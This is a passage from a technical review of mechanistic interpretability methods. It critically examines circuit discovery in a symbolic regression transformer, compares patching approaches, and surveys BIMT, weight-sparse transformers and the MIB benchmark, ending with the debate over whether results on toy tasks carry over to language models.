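The researchers recommend mean patching, partly because of these results. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the mean-patching group leaves out addition and multiplication. For those two operators, mean patching produced circuits with no components. The decoder wrote a plus or a multiplication sign even when averages had replaced the whole encoder, probably because these operators are so common in its training data. But mean patching still did better on the four operators tested with both methods. All eight of its circuits were correct, compared with two of eight for the other method.

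At least two of the 13 passes are doubtful. Faithfulness is defined by the absolute difference from the full model, so a circuit that does much better than the model should fail. Yet one logarithm circuit counts as correct with a top-1 accuracy of 0.66, compared with the full model's 0.31. A tangent circuit also passes, although its reported top-1 accuracy is 0.38 and the model's is 0.50. Another logarithm circuit passes on its logit score, but its top-1 accuracy is zero, which means it never ranks the logarithm first.

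Van Breda and Acar consider it a good sign when a circuit outperforms the full model. They took 100 expressions for which the full model didn't have the right operator in its top three, and found that the circuits corrected up to 23.2% of these failures. They think the retained components are more specialised and less affected by unrelated computation. That is possible, and it might help someone who wants a better symbolic regression program. But a circuit that corrects the model's failures is inaccurate as an explanation of NeSymReS. The average activations might also make an operator more likely regardless of the data. Testing the circuits on expressions without that operator would show whether they still write it.

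### Iterative patching, attribution and probes

The usual alternative to PATCHES is *iterative patching*, which starts with the whole encoder and goes through it layer by layer, removing each component if doing so does little harm. Removing one component early can make later ones indispensable, so the result depends on the order. Across the 24 settings in which van Breda and Acar ran both methods, iterative patching produced circuits with 83 components on average, compared with 66 for PATCHES. Iterative patching found the smaller circuit only once, for the sine, with 56 components instead of 57.

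A third method ranks components by how much the logit score changes when each one is replaced on its own. The researchers call this *direct logit attribution*, though the term usually means reading a component's direct contribution to the output scores without replacing anything. They started with a fully patched encoder and restored its components in order of rank. For the sine, restoring the first 50 brought no improvement, and the encoder needed almost all its components to become faithful. This may be because components compensate for one another, as in the hydra effect. The result also shows that faithfulness is a demanding criterion, since the top 57 components in this ranking would have failed it.

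For the last comparison, van Breda and Acar picked ten components inside each circuit and ten outside, and trained probes, which are small networks, to tell from a component's activations whether the formula contained the operator. For the 57-component sine circuit, the probes' average accuracy was 0.94 inside and 0.93 outside. Only two of the 28 comparisons were statistically significant, both for logarithms, where the accuracy was 0.96 inside and 0.88 outside. With 28 comparisons at the 5% level, chance alone would produce one or two significant results on average.

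The researchers take this as further evidence that probes can't identify the components a model uses, but it supports that conclusion only if the model doesn't use any components outside the circuit. The two sine circuits cast doubt on that, because a component can be outside one circuit and inside another.

### The patching method changes the answer

The number of components in a circuit depends heavily on how the researchers looked for it:

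| Operator | Mean, accuracy | Mean, logit | Resample, accuracy | Resample, logit | Single replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine | 57 | 52 | 63 | 62 | 69 |
| Cosine | 61 | 77 | 77 | 81 | 79 |
| Tangent | 65 | 66 | 76 | 63 | 79 |
| Logarithm | 50 | 47 | 84 | 47 | 70 |

Part of the reason is that each method removes different information. The average activations contain almost nothing about a particular data set, so the circuit has to supply everything the decoder needs. Resample patching leaves in place whatever the altered formulas share with the original, such as the x1 in x1 + sin(x2), so its circuits only have to supply what is specific to the sine. Most of these circuits are larger, even though they have less to supply. Van Breda and Acar suggest that this is because the patch excludes the target operator, so more components are needed to preserve it.

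Single replacement often fails to remove the operator. When cosine data replaced sine data throughout the encoder, sine was still among the decoder's top three predictions 70% of the time. This is unsurprising, because a cosine is a shifted sine, and Biggio and colleagues found that NeSymReS sometimes outputs one in place of the other. In such cases the completeness criterion is almost impossible to meet, and failing it is evidence against the patch rather than the circuit. The same applies to resample patching for logarithms, which leaves a top-3 accuracy of 0.54 even with the whole encoder replaced.

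Language models have the same problem. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) re-examined a well-known circuit for identifying who receives something in a sentence, and found that resample patching gave it lower faithfulness scores than mean patching. The paper warns that the circuit's discoverers might have found a different circuit, and so a different algorithm, if they had used another method. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), setting neurons to zero led to opposite conclusions from resampling the same neurons.

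A low completeness score can be misleading too. In the printed results for powers, the operator is always in the top three when averages replace the whole encoder, but never when they replace only an 88-component circuit. The other 29 components must be pushing the decoder towards something else, so the drop to zero doesn't simply measure how much information about powers the circuit held. Replacing random sets of the same size would be a useful control. If replacing any 57 components also eliminates the sine, the completeness score of the 57-component sine circuit means very little.

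### What half an encoder explains

The sine circuit contains 49% of the encoder's components. Van Breda and Acar think this is because the small vocabulary of about 20 symbols forces the network to spread complex syntax over many components, but they don't test this. Another possible explanation is that their components are too coarse. An attention head may do several jobs, and the search has to keep the whole head even if the sine depends on only one of those jobs.

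A list of components doesn't explain the method a network uses. The network might recognise a sine from repeating values, from outputs that stay between −1 and 1, or from something no person would think of. Van Breda and Acar don't assign roles like these to the heads, so their circuits show which parts of the encoder are involved in a behaviour but not how those parts produce it.

It is also unclear how specific the locations are. The researchers report that circuits for the same operator share most of their components, and take this as a sign that different operators have distinct circuits. But two random sets of 57 and 61 components, the sizes of one sine and one cosine circuit, would share about 30, so overlaps of around half are no more than chance would produce. Sine, cosine and tangent circuits are no more similar to one another than to those for addition or powers. Only one component,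 the MLP in the output block, appears in all 28 circuits. The encoder has to read the same kind of data for every operator, so if each component had a fixed function, we would expect the circuits to have more components in common. The small overlap suggests that many components are interchangeable.

Van Breda and Acar found one clear case of this when they searched for a circuit for monomials, formulas such as c·x1²·x2 that consist of a single product of powers. A circuit with 69 components passed, but other heads could replace two of those components, so five circuits were acceptable.

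Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied such alternatives more systematically in language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a symbol that had appeared earlier in a sequence. The researchers extracted 75 circuits, using common or rare words and repeating each search three times. The circuits had different connections, but each worked about as well on the other kinds of words, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of their performance. The researchers conclude that a single circuit doesn't identify the mechanism. However, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports alternative circuits that were not functionally interchangeable.

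Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that scores depend on what counts as part of a circuit. Keeping all the outgoing connections of the selected components, instead of only the selected connections, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. PATCHES selects whole components with all their connections, so its faithfulness scores are based on the more lenient definition of a circuit.

The known formula specifies the next symbol but not the correct circuit, so all three criteria are based on a circuit's effects. An interchange intervention would be a stronger test. If the sine circuit determines which operator the decoder writes, copying its activations from a run on x1 + exp(x2) into a run on x1 + sin(x2) should make the decoder write an exponential. Components needed only to read the data would be unlikely to pass this test.

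The search method also needs to be tested on a network whose mechanism is at least partly known. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue, and confirmed that the rules relied on different components in six of them. Their method detected the difference in all six. A small formula-writing transformer could be trained in a similar way.

### Other transformers that write formulas

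Van Breda and Acar believe theirs is the first mechanistic study of a symbolic regression transformer. The claim is safest if limited to circuits, because Slepukhin, Akinkugbe and colleagues, in *Mechanistic Interpretability Via Learning Differential Equations*, describe a project that applied other interpretability tools to a similar model, ODEFormer. This transformer, which has 86 million parameters, receives measurements of a quantity over time and writes an equation for its rate of change.

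They hypothesized that the encoder calculates the rate of change and the decoder compares it with candidate formulas. They tested the first part on S-shaped growth curves. One attention head concentrated on the steep part of the curve, and probes could read when the growth was fastest, but not how fast it was. As the researchers acknowledge, these results don't establish the first part, because a network can find the steepest point of such a curve without calculating its slope everywhere, for example by finding the point halfway between the lowest and highest values. They found little evidence for the second part, since probes couldn't reliably read how well the chosen equation fitted the data.

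They read the decoder's provisional answer after each layer as it wrote the equation for exponential decay. The sign was plus at layer 6 and became the correct minus only at layer 8. They suspect that the training data biased the network towards plus. This kind of result shows more about how the network reaches its answer than a list of components does, but it comes from simple examples, and the project was still at an intermediate stage.

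*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) uses a much smaller transformer, with about 180,000 parameters, that also names operators. It receives whole numbers a, b, c and d, where d comes from applying one operator to a and b, then a second to that result and c. It has to identify both operators, from seven candidates such as AND, OR and shifts of binary digits, and apply them to new numbers. In a substitution test that swapped a and b, the operator that should have stayed the same did so in 94% to 100% of cases. This test is closer to the one proposed for the sine circuit, because it specifies in advance which part of the answer should change and which should not.

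It isn't known how far the NeSymReS circuits would apply to other formula-writing transformers. *Analyzing Generalization in Pre-Trained Symbolic Regression* (2025) compared four and found that their accuracy and their success at recovering formulas could differ significantly. Its own test model has four encoder layers and 16 decoder layers. In a model like that, much of the operator selection may happen in the decoder, which van Breda and Acar did not search.

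## What changes between formula tasks, transformers and language models

Unlike the expressions that NeSymReS writes, most of the text that a language model writes has no target formula. Several settings lie between a small network fitted to a formula and a pretrained language model, and they differ in how much researchers know about the right answer:

| Setting | What is known about the function | What is known about the mechanism | What researchers can score | What is missing |
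|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLPs fitted to formulas | The correct output for every input | Little, unless someone set the weights by hand | Predictions, importance scores, swaps of intermediate quantities | Attention, tokens, an answer key for the steps |
| Networks trained on modular arithmetic | Every correct answer, in a finite table | Not given, but researchers have reverse-engineered several networks | Accuracy after removing parts, agreement with earlier findings | An independent answer key, natural language |
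| Transformers with a built-in algorithm (Tracr, InterpBench) | Every correct answer | The program or circuit that someone chose | How much of the circuit a method finds, and how much it adds | Ordinary training |
| Small trained transformers | Often every correct answer, on a narrow task | Unknown until someone works it out | The effects of removing or swapping parts | An answer key, competition from other tasks |
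| Pretrained language models | Correct answers on selected tasks | Unknown, apart from some published circuits | Faithfulness on those tasks, agreement with published circuits | A complete target and an answer key |

Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) point out in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* that these weights are readable because of the compiler, not because of anything the model learned. InterpBench is a 2024 collection of transformers that researchers trained to implement chosen circuits. Their weights come from training, as in an ordinary model, but a person still designed each circuit.

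### What language models add

Attention makes the flow of information depend on the input. In an MLP, a weight connects the same two neurons whatever the input is. In an attention head, apart from a scaling factor, position i receives

Σ aij·vj, where aij = exp(qi·kj) / Σ exp(qi·kl).

The first sum runs over the positions j, and the second over all positions l. The vector vj carries the information from position j, while the *query* qi and the *key* kj determine how much of it reaches position i. The model calculates all three from its current activations, so a drawing of the weights can't show which positions exchange information on a particular input. Researchers have to explain both what information a head moves and what determines which positions it comes from.

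Many checks on formula networks move an input slightly and measure the slope, but language models take discrete tokens, and no token lies halfway between "Mary" and "John". Researchers have to replace whole words, and their choice of replacement partly defines the task. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of replacing a name with a random one, which tests only whether the model prefers the right name to a random name. Models also split text into tokens differently. Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 split numbers into single digits, so *MIB* leaves them out of one of its arithmetic comparisons.

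Superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has neurons, where a feature is any property of the input that the network represents, such as whether a word is inside quotation marks. For example, two neurons can represent three features as directions 120 degrees apart. Reading one feature then also picks up −0.5 times the value of any other active feature, since the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5. The errors stay small on average if features are rarely active together, but no neuron represents only one feature. A network fitted to a short formula has many neurons and few quantities to represent, so it requires little superposition, and a method can do well on formulas without handling it. A harder task could train a narrow network on many formulas at once, with only one or two active for any input.

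Superposition can also create *interference weights*, which are connections that arise from the overlap between features and serve no purpose. Researchers first studied them in toy networks, and later demonstrated one in a trained transformer in a note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online publication on interpretability. The note is about *virtual weights*, the effective connections between parts of a network that may be several layers apart. Removing the least effective 70% of them raised the model's loss by only about 0.01, but helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size, so judging importance by the thickness of lines in a network diagram would miss some that matter.

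Researchers haven't settled how badly superposition affects neurons in practice. A common remedy is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a network that learns to represent a layer's activations with a few active features from a very large set. But *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, reports that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do.

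The last obstacle is the lack of a complete target formula. In *indirect object identification*, a model has to continue a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The rule is to pick the name that occurs only once. In tests by Mueller and colleagues, Qwen-2.5 0.5B followed this rule 99% of the time, GPT-2 small 92%, Gemma-2 2B 83% and Llama-3.1 8B 71%. The rule therefore describes the task better than it describes the behavior of some of the models. It also covers only sentences of this kind, while the components that carry it out may have other functions in other text.

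### BIMT beyond formulas

BIMT, which penalises long connections during training, is an example of how a method's results can change with the setting. Liu and colleagues used it on an MLP that learns addition modulo 59, where sums wrap around as on a clock with 59 hours. The function has only 3,481 possible input pairs, so it fits in a table.

Earlier researchers had found that networks often solve this task by placing numbers on circles. If a sits at the angle 2πka/59 for some whole number k, and b at the corresponding angle, the identity

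cos(α + β) = cos α·cos β − sin α·sin β

lets the network add the two angles. It can then score each candidate answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59), which is 1 for the correct answer. With k = 1, the nearest wrong answers score 0.994, so a single circle barely separates them from the right one. Adding the scores from a second circle with k = 8 gives the correct answer 2 and the best wrong answer 1.68.

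The BIMT network had three modules. Two placed the numbers on circles, and the third arranged them in a bow-tie shape. Removing a single module cut accuracy from 100% to 15.25%, 29.33% or 33.67%, depending on which one was removed, while guessing would give 1.7%. Liu and colleagues compare this to majority voting, and they usually found an odd number of modules in networks trained from other random seeds.

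A strict majority vote can't produce those figures if removing a module only takes away its vote. For the vote to always be right, at most one of the three modules can be wrong on any pair, so their error rates can total at most 100%. With one module removed, the vote can fail only where one of the other two is wrong, so the error rates of those two must total at least 84.75%, 70.67% or 66.33%, depending on which module is missing. Adding these figures counts each module twice, so the three error rates would have to total at least half the sum, or about 111%, which is more than the 100% allowed. More likely, each module contributes graded evidence, as the circles do. Removing a module may also disturb the layers that follow, which would make the drop larger.

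Liu and colleagues also trained a network to combine reorderings of four objects. Nine of the neurons that represent the reorderings stayed active, which matches the 3 × 3 matrices that mathematicians use to represent them only in the number of entries. One neuron encoded only whether a reordering was even or odd, and the best linear map from the matrices to the nine neurons left 56% of the neurons' squared values unexplained.

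The next step was a transformer with two layers and one attention head in each. It receives x1, y1 and x, where y1 = w·x1 for some w between 1 and 3, and has to predict w·x. The target formula is

y = (y1/x1)·x,

so w = y1/x1 is the obvious intermediate quantity. BIMT again left few active neurons, and the loss rose from 7.2 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. Several neurons correlated with w, but none determined it. Instead, pairs of neurons carried information about w in a nonlinear way.

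In the distance network, one neuron tracked the sum under the root. In the transformer, the drawing shows where to look but doesn't isolate w. Attention may be the reason, or the transformer may calculate x/x1 first and multiply it by y1, which doesn't require w. Liu and colleagues leave open whether BIMT would still work on larger problems.

### One task, two mechanisms

A mechanism from a small transformer may also be the wrong guess for a large one. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, reduced the task with Mary and John to six names in a fixed pattern, which allows only 60 sequences. A transformer with one layer and one attention head narrowed the answer down to the two names in the sequence but gave each a probability of about a half. With two heads it was always right. Roughly speaking, one head adds both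 names to the output, and the other adds the correct name and subtracts the wrong one:

(correct + wrong) + (correct − wrong) = 2 × correct.

GPT-2 small solves the natural-language version with several kinds of heads that work in sequence. Adhikari suggests that its circuit is more complex because GPT-2 had to learn many tasks at once. The small task is also easier because every training batch contained all 60 sequences, so a model can reach perfect accuracy without learning a rule that works for new names. Even at this scale, the mechanism varied. In a model with two layers of one head each, the second layer relied on the first to determine where its information came from.

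### Language models with few connections

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea of training for few connections to language models. The OpenAI team trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained. Because the others are exactly zero, these models avoid the problem in BIMT drawings of connections too faint to see.

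The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which a model chooses between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it when every activation outside the circuit was replaced with its average. These circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuits severely harmed performance.

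The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One of its attention heads averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a high average indicates a list inside a list. If this explanation is right, the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one, because two open brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.05 among 40. Gao and colleagues found that the complete model does make this mistake, and so do dense models of similar ability. They could also produce the opposite error by placing unmatched brackets in a comment before the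 list. These predictions are better evidence than the circuit's own score, because they concern how the whole model behaves on new inputs.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of comparable ability, and the researchers had difficulty scaling them beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They studied three tasks by hand, chosen because the circuits looked simple, and each took about a day. They don't expect to fully interpret the largest models this way.

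To study existing models, researchers trained *bridges*, which translate activations between a dense model and a sparse one. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model. This made the dense model much more likely to end a string with a single quotation mark when the string had begun with a double one. A similar change to a signal for lines that end in a colon had a weaker effect.

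*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) reproduces the main results on models trained on simple stories, but gives four lines of evidence that the pruned circuits don't reflect the models' true computations. This can happen because the search procedure rewards circuits that are small and do the task well, whether or not they take the same steps as the model. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that replacing activations with averages is an imperfect test of faithfulness. Drori's objection is weaker for the bracket explanation, which correctly predicted mistakes by the complete model.

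Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoid choosing a task by asking when each individual weight matters. They set a weight to zero and find the tokens where the model's predictions change most. A separate language model then proposes up to 100 short rules to describe those places. To test a rule, they restore the weight only where the rule applies and measure how much of the damage disappears:

recovery = 1 − (Lrule − Lfull) / (Lzero − Lfull).

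Here Lfull is the loss of the intact model, Lzero the loss without the weight, and Lrule the loss with the weight restored where the rule applies. If these are 2.00, 2.10 and 2.02, the recovery is 0.8. A weight counts as interpretable if its rule recovers at least 75% of the damage, the opposite rule recovers at most 25%, and the rule applies to no more than half of the text. These are the shares of non-zero weights that passed:

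| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Reliably, over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two models trained on stories make the fairest comparison because they share a design and a training text. Weights in the sparse model were about six times as likely to have a reliable rule as those in the other model. In Pythia, 12.0% of weights seemed interpretable but only 0.4% passed reliably on new text, so a test without new text would be misleading. Even in the best model, 85% of the remaining weights had no reliable rule, and a rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it does.

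### MIB

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) compares methods on the same tasks and models. The tasks are indirect object identification, two-digit addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. Four of the five models are the pretrained ones already mentioned, from GPT-2 small with 117 million parameters to Llama with eight billion. The fifth is a transformer that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known circuit for indirect object identification.

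One track tests methods that find circuits. A method scores every connection, and the benchmark keeps the highest-scoring 0.1%, then 0.2%, and so on up to all of them. At each size it calculates

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing)),

where m is the difference between the raw scores for two competing answers. If m is 4 for the full model, 0 with everything patched and 3 for the circuit, faithfulness is 0.75. The *circuit-model distance* is the average gap between faithfulness and 1 across all sizes. This measure also penalises circuits that outperform the model, as one of the logarithm circuits in NeSymReS did. A second measure rewards circuits for performing well, for researchers who want to know what helps the model.

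The best method overall was a form of *edge attribution patching*. Patching connections one at a time takes too long in large models, so edge attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying the change in each activation by the slope of m. The best version averages the slope over five steps between two inputs, as integrated gradients does.

The other track uses interchange interventions to test methods that locate a quantity inside a model. Distributed alignment search did best, and SAE features did no better than ordinary neurons. When the quantity was the answer to an easy science question, average accuracy across Gemma's layers was 88% with alignment search, 82% with selected neurons and 70% with SAE features. When it was the carry in addition, alignment search got only 31% in Gemma, slightly below the 32% to 33% of the alternatives, but led with 54% in Llama.

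These low scores are hard to interpret without knowing how the models compute their answers. The methods may have failed to find the carry, or the models may not use one. The second explanation is plausible for Llama, which barely got worse at addition when Sutter and colleagues deleted a supposed carry.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the same benchmark. On the circuit track, combining the scores of several methods helped, as did dropping connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples. On the other track, nonlinear maps brought significant gains. How much of that gain is real depends on how well the same maps score on untrained models.

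### Whether rankings carry over

Mueller and colleagues ran many of the same methods on the known circuit and on pretrained models, which gives the most direct evidence on whether results on small tests predict results on larger ones. On the known circuit, the score is the chance that a method ranks a connection inside the circuit above one outside it, so guessing gives about 0.5 and higher is better. The other columns show the circuit-model distance, where lower is better.

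| Method | Known circuit | GPT-2, names | Qwen, names | Llama, names | Llama, easy science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution, slopes averaged over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Edge attribution, average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| Edge attribution, activations from another input | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Edge attribution, slopes averaged over inputs (best overall) | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
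| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Node attribution, averaged slopes | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| Node attribution | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The methods ranked similarly on GPT-2 and Llama, which is about 70 times larger. On the task with names, the rank correlation is 0.96 for the seven methods with scores in every column, excluding random scores. It falls to 0.67 between GPT-2 on names and Llama on science questions, so changing the task altered the rankings more than changing the model did. The correlation between the known circuit and Llama on names is 0.62, which could be due to chance with only seven methods.

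For two methods, the test on the known circuit was a poor guide to performance on some language models. Information flow routes, which looks for similar activations at the two ends of a connection without intervening, matched the overall winner on the known circuit but did worse than random scores on Llama. Exact patching did worse than random scores on the known circuit but was the best method on GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they gave it too few examples because it takes so long to run. It did poorly on Qwen with the same task, so success on one pretrained model doesn't reliably predict success on another. Arad and colleagues report an even larger decline for a newer method that scores whole paths through the network. Its result, where lower is better, went from 0.02 on GPT-2 to 0.57 on Qwen.

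Part of the disagreement may come from the scoring. The test on the known circuit measures whether a method found particular connections, while the tests on pretrained models measure whether the circuit it found behaves like the model. A method could do well on one measure and badly on the other even in the same network. None of these comparisons includes a network trained on a formula, so they don't show how well results on formula tasks predict results on language models.

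In pretrained models, published circuits could substitute for an answer key. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, trained a program to prune the connections of GPT-2 small and applied it to seven behaviours it hadn't been trained on. Six of these have published components, 44 in total, and the program's circuits contained 42 of them. However, even the smallest circuit kept 480 of the model's roughly 32,000 connections. Those have 960 ends, or about six for each of the model's 158 components, so a random circuit of that size would also find nearly all the published components if a component counts as found whenever one of its connections remains. Khadka compared the circuits with random ones only on how faithfully they reproduced the behaviour. With a known circuit, researchers could also count the connections that don't belong.

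### The dispute over toy tasks

Toy tasks are useful because they expose broken methods with little effort and allow exact checks. For example, a handcrafted network exposed a fault in DeepLIFT's software. Node attribution did badly on the known circuit in MIB, and this was a correct warning, since it also did badly on the science questions.

Some methods tested on toy tasks have also been applied to large models. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that the researchers tested on Tracr's known circuits. In GPT-2 small, it found circuits that were consistently more faithful than those found by earlier methods, and the researchers also applied it to models with billions of parameters. Findings can carry over too, as the interference weights and the bracket mistake show.

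Critics, including the researcher Stephen Casper, object that toy tasks reward methods that never reach useful problems. Their argument is strong, since a method can succeed because of what the toy task leaves out. A network fitted to a formula has few quantities to represent and a short description known to exist, and neither may be true of a language model. Gao and colleagues themselves acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that can't be described simply. Researchers may then keep improving a method on toy tasks because progress there is easy to measure.

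Some of the evidence fits that criticism. BIMT's drawings were less informative for a tiny transformer than for formulas, and symbolic distillation did much worse on a language model than on small networks. Training with sparse weights did work on language models, but it takes too much compute to use on the largest ones.

"Never" is too strong given the record of edge pruning, but that record doesn't settle whether the problems were useful. Choosing a quotation mark or a name is a test case, and people don't need interpretability to understand it. Gao and colleagues propose training sparse models with bridges on narrow, important behaviours such as deception and refusal, but they report no results on these.

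Toy tasks can also mislead researchers who use them as a quick filter for methods. Discarding every method that scored below 0.5 on the known circuit would have removed the best method for GPT-2 and kept one that did worse than random on Llama. It therefore makes sense to look for the cause of a low score before rejecting a method, and to try high-scoring methods on several larger models. The critics' claim needs a different test, in which one team picks a method using only toy tasks, another picks one using only language models, and both try to predict failures that matter to a model's users.
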